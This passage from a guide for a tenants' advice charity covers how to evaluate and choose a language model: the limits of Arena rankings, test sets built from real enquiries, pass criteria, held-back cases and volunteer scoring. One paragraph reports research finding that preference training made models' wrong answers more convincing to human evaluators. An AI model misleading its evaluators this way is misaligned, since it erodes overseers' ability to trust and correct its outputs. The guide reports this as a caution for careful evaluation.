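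The MT-bench ranking was much sturdier. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, to change the leader. They attribute this to its expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also has only six models, and six models of quite different strength would be hard to reorder whoever was voting.

Arena rankings can also be manipulated deliberately. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. Each could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination raised one by 45. The cause is the Bradley–Terry model itself, which behaves much like an election rule called the Borda count. Under that rule, a candidate earns points for every rival a voter ranks below it, so its final position depends partly on which other candidates are standing. Even without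 cheating, including or leaving out another company's models moved some models by as many as four places.

Fleisig and colleagues tested manipulation on a smaller set of votes, not on the live site. They found that the effort needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so it is harder to distort than the specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, which are closer in size to the set they tested. A jump of several places in a specialised ranking is therefore a poor reason to change supplier.

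### One ranking for many kinds of user

A model's overall Arena score depends on what visitors ask about. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 subjects and found that about 30% concerned programming and related technical work. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these greetings, though the replies were often about equally good.

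The same study ranked the models separately within each subject and compared the results with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, but fell to 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models in the study made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics.

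Chance accounts for some of these differences, because each subject has far fewer votes than the whole. Jung and colleagues adjusted for small samples, and chance would be unlikely to explain a move from outside the top 20 to the top five. Their subjects include legal and compliance questions, and a ranking for that subject would be more useful to the tenants' charity than the overall table, provided it was based on enough votes.

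Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that a single ranking hides disagreements between groups of voters. When they fitted a single ranking to 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages, it could predict the winner with at least 70% confidence for only 10.3% of votes.

That figure is less damning than it looks. Under the formula above, 70% confidence requires a gap of about 147 points, but Arena tends to pair models with similar scores because those comparisons are the most informative, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Even a perfectly accurate ranking would seldom reach that confidence for such pairs.

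The paper also reports that about 72% of votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But close contests also produce this result, whether or not the voters form distinct groups. If one model wins 57 of 100 votes, the other model's 43 votes cancel 43 of those, so 86% of all the votes cancel out.

Moondra and colleagues mistakenly give the top model a 53% chance of beating a model 50 points below it, and conclude that the result is close to random. The formula they print gives 57%. Replacing the 10 in that formula with e (about 2.718) gives 53%.

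The evidence on language is stronger. Rankings based on votes in a single language or language family separated the models more widely and fitted the votes better than the overall ranking did. Rankings based on random groups of votes did not separate the models more widely. The top five models' ranks within individual language families differed from their overall ranks by an average of 5 to 14 places, depending on the model. Grok 4 ranked last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

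The true effect is probably smaller than these figures imply. Moondra and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models, and judged each ranking on the votes that had produced it. In the group for Italian creative writing, the method ranked four models although voters had never compared some of the pairs. Still, the result is another reason to look for scores in the languages the charity's tenants write in.

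### Popular answers and correct ones

Voters can prefer an answer without knowing whether it is true, which is the most serious difficulty for an advice service. Jung and colleagues measured this with mathematics questions that have one right answer. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers, and the team kept the 2,143 questions on which the models agreed. In the 23% of these where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

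So voters reward correctness, but not reliably. Their most visible mistakes were on questions that took some effort to check, such as those involving taxes, discount rates and square roots. Leaving out the questions on which the two markers disagreed probably removed some of the harder ones, which would make the voters look better than they are. Voters may well do even worse on housing questions, because few people know how many days' notice a landlord has to give, whereas a visitor can redo a sum on a calculator.

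When both answers are correct, voters often seem to choose by presentation. Both answers were right in 67% of the cases, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. The answers in those pairs shared fewer stylistic traits than randomly paired answers, so Jung and colleagues suspect that style tipped the choice. About half of the winning answers stood out as concise and nearly half as elaborate, so voters didn't consistently favour one style.

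Arena can correct for part of this. Its style control method extends the Bradley–Terry calculation to include differences in length and formatting between the two answers, so a model gets less credit for votes that extra length or bullet points would explain. The correction works only for features that a program can count, so a model still gets full credit if a confident tone wins votes for a wrong answer.

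Votes still contain a good deal of information. According to AI Engineer, the 2024 paper that introduced Chatbot Arena found that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' ratings. The best independent support comes from *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025), whose 14-day arena collected 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 Basque speakers. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.80 with the models' average scores on Basque benchmarks.

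Scores on benchmarks originally written in Basque correlated most strongly with the Basque votes. The correlation was weaker for benchmarks translated from English into Basque. Average scores on English benchmarks had no statistically significant correlation with the votes, and scores on Spanish benchmarks had none at all.

Part of the agreement between votes and benchmarks comes from the wide range of models, as with the benchmark correlations in the previous section. Most entrants were variants of one small model, and their quality varied enormously. The weakest entrant scored 722 in the arena and the strongest, GPT-4o, scored 1,188. Votes and benchmarks were very likely to agree on models that far apart, but they disagreed about the two commercial models at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every benchmark, averaging 85.5% against 81.5%, but finished 35 points behind it in the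 arena, a gap slightly wider than the margins of error.

Sainz and colleagues also asked voters to judge the content of an answer separately from its language. Their largest model matched the two commercial ones on the quality of its Basque but fell well short of GPT-4o on content. A single vote for the better answer would have combined those two results. An organisation that compares drafts in-house can do the same by asking for separate verdicts on what a draft tells the reader and how well it reads.

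### What a deployer may infer from a rank

Suppose Arena gave candidate A 1,480 points, candidate C 1,450 and candidate B 1,380, each with a margin of error of 8 points either way (invented figures). A's lead over C is larger than the margins, so it is probably real, but A would win only 54 of every 100 votes between them. Against B, A would win 64, so visitors would still prefer B's answer more than a third of the time, and B costs a twelfth as much. Scores like these justify keeping all three on the shortlist. If B trailed A by 300 points, it would win only about 15 votes in 100, and the charity would want a specific reason to spend volunteers' time on it.

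Before relying on a score, the charity should check that it belongs to the exact version on sale and that Arena no longer marks it as preliminary. Even then, the model will be configured differently, because Arena lets the developer choose its standing instructions and the charity will write its own. The prompts differ too. Singh and colleagues noted in 2025 that the site accepted at most 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. A tenant's message with a full guide attached could easily exceed that, so the chat votes from that period are weak evidence of how a model handles long documents.

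An arena score is most useful for work that readers can judge on sight. A charity choosing a model to draft fundraising letters could give the score considerable weight, because it mainly wants letters that people like. For replies to tenants, the score helps indicate whether a draft will be clear and pleasant to read, which matters because a frightened tenant may not act on advice that is hard to follow. But it is a poor guide to whether the deadline is right, so the charity should check a popular model's facts as strictly as any other's.

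A middling overall rank is a weak reason to drop a model that looks strong on more relevant evidence. A buyer who needed help with spreadsheets in 2025 and considered only the overall top 20 would have missed three of the five models that voters liked best for that kind of work.

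## Turning real work into test cases and pass criteria

With three candidate models chosen, the charity needs enquiries to test them on and a rule for deciding which drafts are acceptable. It first states the task and how much harm each kind of error would do. Then it collects real enquiries, removes personal data and sorts them. Next it runs a model on a small part of the set, reads the drafts, notes what is wrong and groups similar faults. It turns the faults that are common or dangerous into yes-or-no criteria. Most of the effort goes into the reading, which takes patience and familiarity with tenants' messages more than technical skill.

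### The task and the cost of errors

The charity already knows the task is to draft replies for volunteers to check and send. It now adds the standard that a draft must be safe to send even if the volunteer corrects only its style.

The charity then lists the errors it can foresee and writes down the harm each would do, from a tenant losing their home to a volunteer losing two minutes. A single error rate would count these errors equally. In 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI products answered American voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated, while 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. An advice service should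 care far more about the second figure.

It is best to decide at this stage, before anyone has a favourite, which errors will rule out a model. The charity decides to reject any model that, after a fair attempt to correct it through the prompt, still misses same-day cases or suggests withholding rent.

### Collecting and sorting real enquiries

Volunteers asked to suggest test questions will remember the strange ones, so the charity should draw enquiries at random from its inbox. The sample should cover a full year, because complaints about mould and broken boilers cluster in winter.

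Someone then removes names, addresses, phone numbers and case references. Dates need more care because the right answer often depends on them. Moving every date in a message by the same number of days disguises them and keeps the gap between a notice and a hearing, although it can push a case past a change in the law. Spelling mistakes, missing facts and rambling should stay, because the model will have to handle them in real use. *AI Evals*, an online guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, warns that redaction software misses sensitive details and that editing can remove the very feature a case was meant to test, so a person should read every cleaned message. The charity should leave out messages with unusual stories that could identify a tenant even without a name.

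The next step is to sort the cases by type, difficulty and risk. Only about 12 of the charity's 400 monthly enquiries need the law centre the same day. A random sample of 100 would contain about three of these, so the charity draws a set number from each group instead. The figures are invented.

| Group | Enquiries in a typical month | Test cases | Working cases | Held-back cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
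| Repairs | 180 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Deposits | 80 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Rent increases | 60 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Eviction notices | 44 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Same-day cases | 12 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Not covered by the guides | 24 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The charity uses the 20 working cases to write its criteria and adjust its prompts, and keeps the other 80 for comparing the candidates. Within each group, it marks a case as hard if the tenant raises several problems at once or leaves out a fact the answer depends on. It makes sure that both the 20 and the 80 include some hard cases.

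The last group, questions that the guides don't answer, is easy to forget because no document lists them. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), a study of a Polish university's chatbot, collected 322 questions that students had recently needed answered. It could not match 49% of them to any single page of the university's material, because the question was too vague or needed live or personal information. A good reply to such a question asks for the missing fact, says that the model can't answer or refers the person elsewhere. A test set can show which models do this only if it includes such questions.

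The test set should include messages in other languages, exactly as tenants wrote them. In Gardner's test, 32% of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Because the test set has a larger share of risky cases than ordinary service, its overall pass rate will not match the rate in service. Suppose a model passes 33 of the 44 held-back cases on repairs, deposits and rent increases (75%), and 18 of the 36 in the other groups (50%). Its overall pass rate is 51 out of 80, or 64%. Repairs, deposits and rent increases make up 80% of a normal month's enquiries, so the expected rate in service is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%, or 70%. The charity should report each group separately and use the weighted figure only to estimate workload.

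### Reading the first drafts

Error analysis means reading outputs and sorting their faults. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. They have taught their method to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and they sell a course on it. *AI Evals* describes its advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", so the advice is based on long practice rather than measurement.

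The reader opens an enquiry beside its draft and writes down the first problem in ordinary words, such as "assumes the notice arrived on the day it was dated" or "never mentions the bailiffs". The note should describe the problem from the tenant's point of view and leave the cause for later. The guide also recommends recording problems the model did not cause, such as a missing link.

Stopping at the first fault saves time, and it makes sense when an early mistake causes the later ones. If the charity's system attaches the repairs guide to a message about eviction, the model's resulting errors about eviction all have the same cause. But a draft can have unrelated faults, and a reviewer who stops at an unfriendly opening could miss a wrong deadline three paragraphs later. The charity reads every draft to the end and gives a dangerous fault priority over any earlier one.

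*AI Evals* suggests reading at least 30 examples unaided before asking a model to help find more, because its early suggestions can bias the reader. Reading then continues to about 100 examples, or until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the list of failure types as a person makes notes and searches earlier records for each new type. A spreadsheet does the same job for a few dozen drafts.

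The charity starts with candidate A's drafts for the 20 working cases. It then runs B and C on the same cases, since criteria based only on A's faults might miss a fault that only B has. Sixty drafts about 20 enquiries are less varied than drafts about 60 separate enquiries. If the last few drafts still show new kinds of fault, the charity should take more enquiries from its inbox rather than using the held-back cases.

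After reading, it groups similar notes and counts them. The invented results give each draft one entry.

| Main fault | Drafts | What the charity does |
|---|---|---|
| Too long | 13 | Adds a length limit to the prompt |
| Wrong deadline, or one based on an assumed date | 11 | Writes a criterion |
| Stiff or alarming tone | 7 | Measures correction time |
| Wrong guide attached | 6 | Repairs the step that chooses the guide |
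| Missed a same-day case | 3 | Writes a criterion |
| Suggested withholding rent | 2 | Writes a criterion |
| Nothing wrong | 18 | |

The most common fault doesn't get a criterion because the prompt never asked for a short reply. *AI Evals* advises correcting such gaps before building a way to measure them. The six drafts with the wrong guide come from two enquiries. All three models failed on both for the same reason, so choosing a different model would not have helped. The models missed a third of the same-day cases, because the 3 misses in 60 drafts all fell among the nine drafts that answered such cases.

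### Why the criteria cannot all come first

Husain calls it a common mistake to write all the criteria before looking at any output, though doing so may seem more rigorous. The best evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine professionals who already used language models in working products. They judged how well a model had picked out the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. A program called EvalGen suggested criteria, collected their good-or-bad marks on outputs, and used those marks to select automatic checks.

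The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant, unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count if the model dropped the hash sign, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

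Seven of the nine chose their criteria before grading anything. One later regretted this and said the program should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The other two graded first and found it useful, and one discovered rules missing from the prompt.

The study followed only nine people working on one task for about an hour, so it cannot show how often criteria drift happens. All nine were programmers judging an unfamiliar task, whereas an experienced housing volunteer would start with firmer ideas about what makes a good reply. The study also gives some support for preparing a list in advance, because eight participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the program's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. The evidence suggests that an early list is useful but will be incomplete.

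Drift can also lower standards. Two participants first failed any output that contained a word other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke that rule, they wanted to require only that most words be proper nouns. That change may be harmless for tweets, but if all three candidates often miscounted the days for answering a notice, the charity might be tempted to accept roughly correct deadlines, and a tenant could then miss the real one.

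The charity can therefore write some criteria at the start and develop others as it reads drafts. Its guides and referral list already specify the deadlines, the rent advice and the same-day cases, and those requirements should not change in response to a draft. *AI Evals* makes a similar exception for constraints where the organisation knows exactly what success looks like. Reading the drafts can still show the charity how to apply a fixed requirement to messy messages, and can reveal faults nobody had thought of.

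Whenever a criterion changes, someone has to rescore every candidate's earlier drafts against the new version. Otherwise the model whose drafts were scored first is judged by a different criterion from the rest. On two occasions, one participant in the study marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, even though the mark no longer reflected that person's judgement.

### Three yes-or-no criteria

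After the first reading, the charity settles on these criteria:

1. Deadlines. Every deadline in the draft matches the guide, counted from the date the tenant gives. If the guide sets a deadline for the tenant's situation, the draft includes it. If the tenant has not given the date, the draft asks for it and does not assume one.
2. Same-day referral. If the message describes any situation on the referral list, the first paragraph of the draft says that the law centre must see the case today.
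3. Rent. The draft never suggests that the tenant may withhold or reduce the rent. If the tenant mentions doing so, the draft warns that arrears give the landlord grounds for a claim.

The second criterion applies only to same-day cases. A model could pass it by sending everyone to the law centre, so the charity also counts unnecessary referrals, but treats them as a nuisance rather than a failure. The third criterion originally required every draft to tell the tenant to keep paying rent. The charity changed it after failing a good reply to someone who had moved out and wanted their deposit back.

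*AI Evals* argues against scoring each draft from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle to avoid a decision. With a yes-or-no question, they have to say what is unacceptable. Where quality has several parts, the guide suggests checking each one separately and recording, for example, that a draft contains four of the five facts it should. Separate checks also make scoring easier. Three participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues struggled to keep all their criteria in mind while giving each output a single overall mark.

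The guide also claims that five-point scales need more cases to reveal a difference between systems, but this is true only if the extra points are mostly noise. If scorers used all five points consistently, the scale would usually need fewer cases, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a serious failure. Untrained volunteers probably won't be that consistent. The distinction also has little value for legal deadlines, since a tenant who files one day late may lose as surely as one who files a week late.

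Yes-or-no criteria suit tone less well, because there is no natural line between acceptable and stiff. The charity mainly wants to know how much work the drafts create, so instead of scoring tone out of five, it times how long a volunteer takes to make each draft fit to send. This measure is finer than pass or fail, and everyone interprets it the same way.

For an overall result, the charity counts a draft as acceptable only if it passes every criterion that applies. *AI Evals* calls the share of acceptable drafts a pass-all rate and recommends keeping the results for each check beside it. Two candidates could both score 80% even if one misses same-day cases and the other leaves out deadlines.

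### When there are no old enquiries

A new service has no past enquiries to use, but it can still find real questions. Kucia and Gawlik collected their 322 questions by surveying 89 students before their chatbot launched. They recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before choosing a system. The testers in Gardner's report copied popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. A new housing charity could do the same by typing "can my landlord" into a search engine, although search phrases leave out most of a tenant's circumstances. People who answer the phones at other organisations can also write down what callers say.

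Staff can also write cases themselves. They know which situations occur and which are dangerous, but because they also know the right terms and which facts matter, the tenants they invent tend to explain their problems too clearly. To avoid this, staff can base each case on their memory of a real caller, including the caller's confusion, and have a colleague remove any word a tenant wouldn't use.

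A language model can write hundreds of cases in minutes, but a simple request for test questions tends to produce generic, repetitive ones. *AI Evals* recommends first listing the ways real messages vary. For the charity, these might be the subject, the urgency and how clearly the tenant writes. Someone then writes around 20 combinations by hand. One might be a message about an eviction notice, with bailiffs due this week but mentioned only in the last line. The model then suggests more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each one into a message.

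Model-written test cases used to choose a model should rank the candidates in the same order as real cases would. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports the most favourable result. Questions that a model wrote from documents ranked other models much as human-written benchmark questions did, with a rank correlation as high as 0.923. But benchmark authors also write complete, answerable questions, so this result is better evidence that a model can write exam questions than that it can write the kind of message a worried tenant would send.

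In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied a situation closer to that of a small organisation. They tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a set of documents and pass the results to a model. Two of their four datasets contained real questions from users of a software company's internal assistants. They compared each set of about 100 human questions with 100 that GPT-4o had written from the same documents. The two sets mostly produced the same ranking of systems when only the search settings differed. When the systems used different models, the rankings often differed and were sometimes nearly reversed.

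That is a bad result for anyone choosing a model, but the study compared at most five models on each dataset. Five models make ten pairs, so a few near-ties could change the ranking. The models are also old, and the team deliberately used a simple method to write the questions. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the generated questions were too simple and specific, and that GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o itself.

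*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni et al., 2025) found a similar bias in tests of search systems. Systems scored higher on model-written queries than on real ones, and those built on GPT models gained most from queries GPT-4 wrote. The systems' ranking changed less than their scores, though the evidence comes from only 31 model-written queries and 51 human ones. An organisation that needs generated test cases should therefore generate them with a model from a company that makes none of the models it is comparing.

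Generated questions are also too long and too evenly spread across topics. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the university's pages. These averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8. A typical generated question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas one student simply wrote "Timetable?". A quarter of the students' answerable questions concerned one page, the academic calendar, but none of the generated questions did.

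These differences made the generated test misleadingly easy. Depending on the search method, the right page was among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would have done equally well on the students' questions.

The most elaborate search method scored highest on the generated questions, with 89.6% against 84.9% for a simpler version of the same system. On the real questions, it found the right page 87 times out of 165, and the simpler version did so 90 times. A difference of three questions is effectively a tie, although Kucia and Gawlik describe it as a reversal of the ranking. A team that trusted the generated test would have picked a method that took 2.7 seconds per question when one that took 1.6 seconds did as well on real questions.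 The real questions, which students wrote in a survey, may also have been shorter than those they would put to a chatbot.

Asking a model for shorter questions doesn't solve the problem. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 real searches of the Danish national encyclopedia with three sets of model-written ones, one of which a model had cut down to keywords. It tested an expensive extra step in which a language model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches for articles that resemble it. With this step, the share of real searches that found any article was 14.2 percentage points higher than with the best cheap method. For the generated keywords, the share was 32.9 points higher, which made the benefit look more than twice as large as it was on real searches.

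Conversations are even harder to imitate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing airline and shop customers in 165 tasks with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake, which raised the assistant's success rate. The best model scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to the human customers, while the people themselves scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The human customers were also acting, and a real tenant facing eviction is likely to be less orderly than both the models and the people in the study.

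More careful methods can produce realistic questions. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), people compared 150 generated searches for scientific papers with human-written ones, without knowing which were which, and found them about equally realistic. Searches that a model wrote without the paper's method were too specific and too formal. However, a test set can still have the wrong mix of questions even if each one is realistic.

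Model-written cases are most useful for finding faults and adding to groups with few real examples. If the charity had received only four same-day messages in a year, it could add eleven invented ones and have the law centre check them. It should not use such cases to choose between models with similar results, or treat the pass rate as a forecast. *AI Evals* lists law among the fields where generated cases often miss important details, and advises comparing them with real ones as soon as any arrive.

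### Holding cases back

Each time the charity changes the prompt after seeing a bad draft, it fits the prompt a little more closely to that enquiry. After several rounds, the drafts for the working cases may look excellent because the prompt now contains the answers to them. *AI Evals* describes this problem, called overfitting, for automatic scoring programs and recommends a final check on examples that have influenced no decision. The same check works for prompts.

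The charity divides its 100 cases before anyone reads a draft, picking the working cases at random within each group. One person keeps the held-back file, and nobody runs a model on it until the prompts are final. The 80 held-back cases may not be enough to tell two close candidates apart, but using most of the set for the comparison gives the charity a better chance.

New faults will appear in the held-back drafts too. The charity can still clarify a criterion, provided it rescores every candidate's drafts, but it should not change a prompt and rerun the same cases. If a prompt has to change, the 80 held-back cases become working cases and the comparison needs new ones. A service with 400 enquiries a month can collect these fairly quickly, but one that receives ten a month has to protect its held-back cases more carefully.

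*AI Evals* suggests that a test set is probably too easy if a system passes every case, and that a 70% pass rate might be more informative. If all three candidates passed 78 of the 80 cases, the charity would learn that any of them could handle those enquiries, but not which one copes best with difficult messages.

### Testing the whole configuration

The test should send each enquiry through the same steps as the live service. For example, a tester who pasted in the correct guide by hand would never have found that some drafts had the wrong guide attached. The charity should save the prompt, the documents the model received, the settings, the exact model version and the date with each draft, so it can trace a failure later.

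Access to current information can matter as much as the choice of model. During California's 2026 primary election, campaign workers monitored what chatbots told voters. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that answers included breaking news within hours when the model searched the web. Without a search, some answers discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential campaign but did not mention that he was now running for governor. Similarly, a model answering housing questions without the charity's current guide could present last year's rules as current.

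Results can also depend on how the model is accessed. In Gardner's report, Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it found comparable results on the web version.

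The objection matters if the aim is to learn what an ordinary voter sees on Claude's website. But a charity that builds its own service through a developer interface needs to test that interface. If the interface lacks a safeguard, the charity's service will lack it too unless the charity adds one, and a good result on the public website would not reveal the problem. Error rates from consumer chatbots therefore cannot replace a test of the charity's own set-up. The charity should also test candidate C through the firm that will host it, because hosting firms sometimes run a compressed version of an open-weight model.

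Tailoring a prompt to one candidate can bias the comparison too. Suppose the charity spends six rounds using candidate A's drafts to improve its prompt, then gives the same prompt to B. In this invented example, A passes 19 of the 20 working cases and B passes 15, a lead of 20 percentage points. On the held-back cases, A passes 64 of 80 and B passes 62, a lead of 2.5 points. Some of the change is luck, because 20 cases is a small sample, but most of A's lead on the working cases may have come from tuning the prompt to A.

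Held-back cases can reveal that a prompt fits particular enquiries too closely, but they don't correct for a prompt that suits A's general tendencies, which are the same in every case. An instruction such as "think about each paragraph of the guide in turn" might improve all of A's drafts but make B's long and unfocused. The charity should begin with a plain prompt that states the task and the criteria, then allow the same number of prompt revisions for each candidate, say three, based on that candidate's drafts for the working cases. The factual instructions should stay the same for every candidate, but the wording, order and examples may differ.

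The charity can also run the plain prompt on the held-back cases for every candidate, which adds 240 drafts to score. If B scores lower than A with the plain prompt but matches it when using its own prompt, the charity knows that B needs more careful instructions and that someone will have to maintain them.

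## Scoring answers without a domain expert on staff

The 80 held-back cases produce 240 drafts, and the charity has no lawyer to score them. Volunteers can do most of the scoring if each judgement is easier than the task. Someone who couldn't write a reply about an eviction notice can check whether the deadline in a draft matches the one in the guide. Asking volunteers whether a draft's advice is correct works much less well.

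### How well untrained readers judge expert advice

In the study closest to the charity's situation, the British paper *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues put 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law to ChatGPT and to lawyers, then asked members of the public how confident they would feel acting on the answers. Fifty readers who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group of 78 also preferred ChatGPT's advice, by a smaller margin. When one question misnamed a traffic law, ChatGPT repeated the wrong name, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to. However, the researchers did not score the answers for accuracy, so the readers may sometimes have preferred the better advice.

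In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded the accuracy of a model's answers to 150 patients' questions. Lay readers then rated the inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Some of the "inaccurate" answers were doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer got that label even if most of the verdicts on it were "maybe". Length cannot explain the result, since the inaccurate answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47, but readers did find the model's answers easier to understand.

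Length and apparent thoroughness can mislead people. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators missed factual errors and treated dense answers with many references as good, even when the references were not credible. Trusting longer answers is risky because models add more speculative detail and make more errors as their answers get longer, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025).

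Training can make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this training made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making it better at the tasks. Evaluators had three to ten minutes for each answer, and the rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.

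Narrowing the question helps only if raters can recognise what they are looking for. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, gave 94 lay people a checklist for a model's replies to people in distress. One item was whether the reply endorsed the person's account of events. The lay majority spotted this in only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Lay readers also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies as about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed the person's account more often. A housing volunteer could similarly miss that a warm draft accepts a tenant's belief that the notice is invalid.

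Agreement between a volunteer and a model judge is not much reassurance either. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had dietitians, psychologists, lay people and GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers to 25 questions in each field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed among themselves 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, the equivalent of one question in 25. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. In their comments, the experts objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 had overlooked, and they preferred short, clear answers where it favoured detailed ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but two raters who like the same things can still miss the same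 errors.

### Checks by code

The simplest checks need no expertise once someone has written the rule. A spreadsheet formula or short program can measure a draft's length, confirm that it gives the law centre's phone number and look for the deadline recorded with the test case. Suppose the eviction guide allows 14 days and a tenant's notice is dated 3 March. The program searches the draft for "17 March", and it applies the same rule to all 240 drafts.

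A text search cannot tell what the words mean. It would fail a correct draft that says "two weeks from the date on your notice", and pass one that wrongly says "you don't need to call the law centre today" because all the right words are there. Searching for "withhold" finds both drafts that suggest withholding rent and drafts that warn against it. The charity should use code to pick out drafts for a person to read when the check depends on meaning, and reserve automatic failure for unmistakable faults such as a blank reply.

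Code can also confirm that a cited document exists. This check is useful because a neat list of references looks like proof to a lay reader, as ScienceAlert notes in its report on an audit of five chatbots. The researchers asked for scientific references 25 times and never got a fully accurate list. The test took place in February 2025, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, so today's models may do better. A document that exists may still have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it.

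### Comparison with a reference answer

Besides its own guides, the charity can take reference answers from official guidance and from past replies that a solicitor approved. For a letter to a tenant, the reference should be a list of points, because two good letters can differ in wording and order. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of models on legal work, uses such a list for public consultations. Under its instructions, the scorer decides only whether the model's output contains each point and does not judge accuracy. That scorer is a language model, but a volunteer could follow the same instructions.

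A single past reply is rarely a complete reference. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) combined three experts' responses into each reference answer, because experts listing the weaknesses of research papers tended to name different but complementary ones. The charity can merge two or three old replies on the same problem and delete anything the current guide contradicts.

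*Evaluating AI for Law* (2024) sorts the results of comparing a draft with a reference into five categories, which a volunteer can use to decide what to do next. A draft passes if it contains the same details as the reference and fails if it contradicts the reference. If it contains only some of the details, the volunteer checks whether a required point is missing. If it contains extra details, somebody has to check whether they are true. If it approaches the question too differently to be compared, it needs a more knowledgeable reader.

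A model judge can also do this matching. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references made judges more accurate on average, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. This is a particular risk after a change in the law.

An answer can match the reference and still have serious faults. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a system that answers questions about tenancy law in New South Wales, all using the same small model but with progressively more safeguards. On 300 held-back questions, the share of answers that matched the reference rose only from 82.3% for the simplest version to 84.0% for the most elaborate. The share with a serious failure, such as an unsupported deadline or a dangerous omission,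 fell from 20.7% to 5.7%. Two versions matched the reference equally often but had serious failures in 11.7% and 8.0% of their answers.

The safeguards targeted the same faults that the second measure counts, so some improvement was to be expected. The most elaborate version also ranked first on both measures. But a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a statistically insignificant gap of 1.7 points and might have chosen the simplest version to save money.

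### Checking each claim against a source

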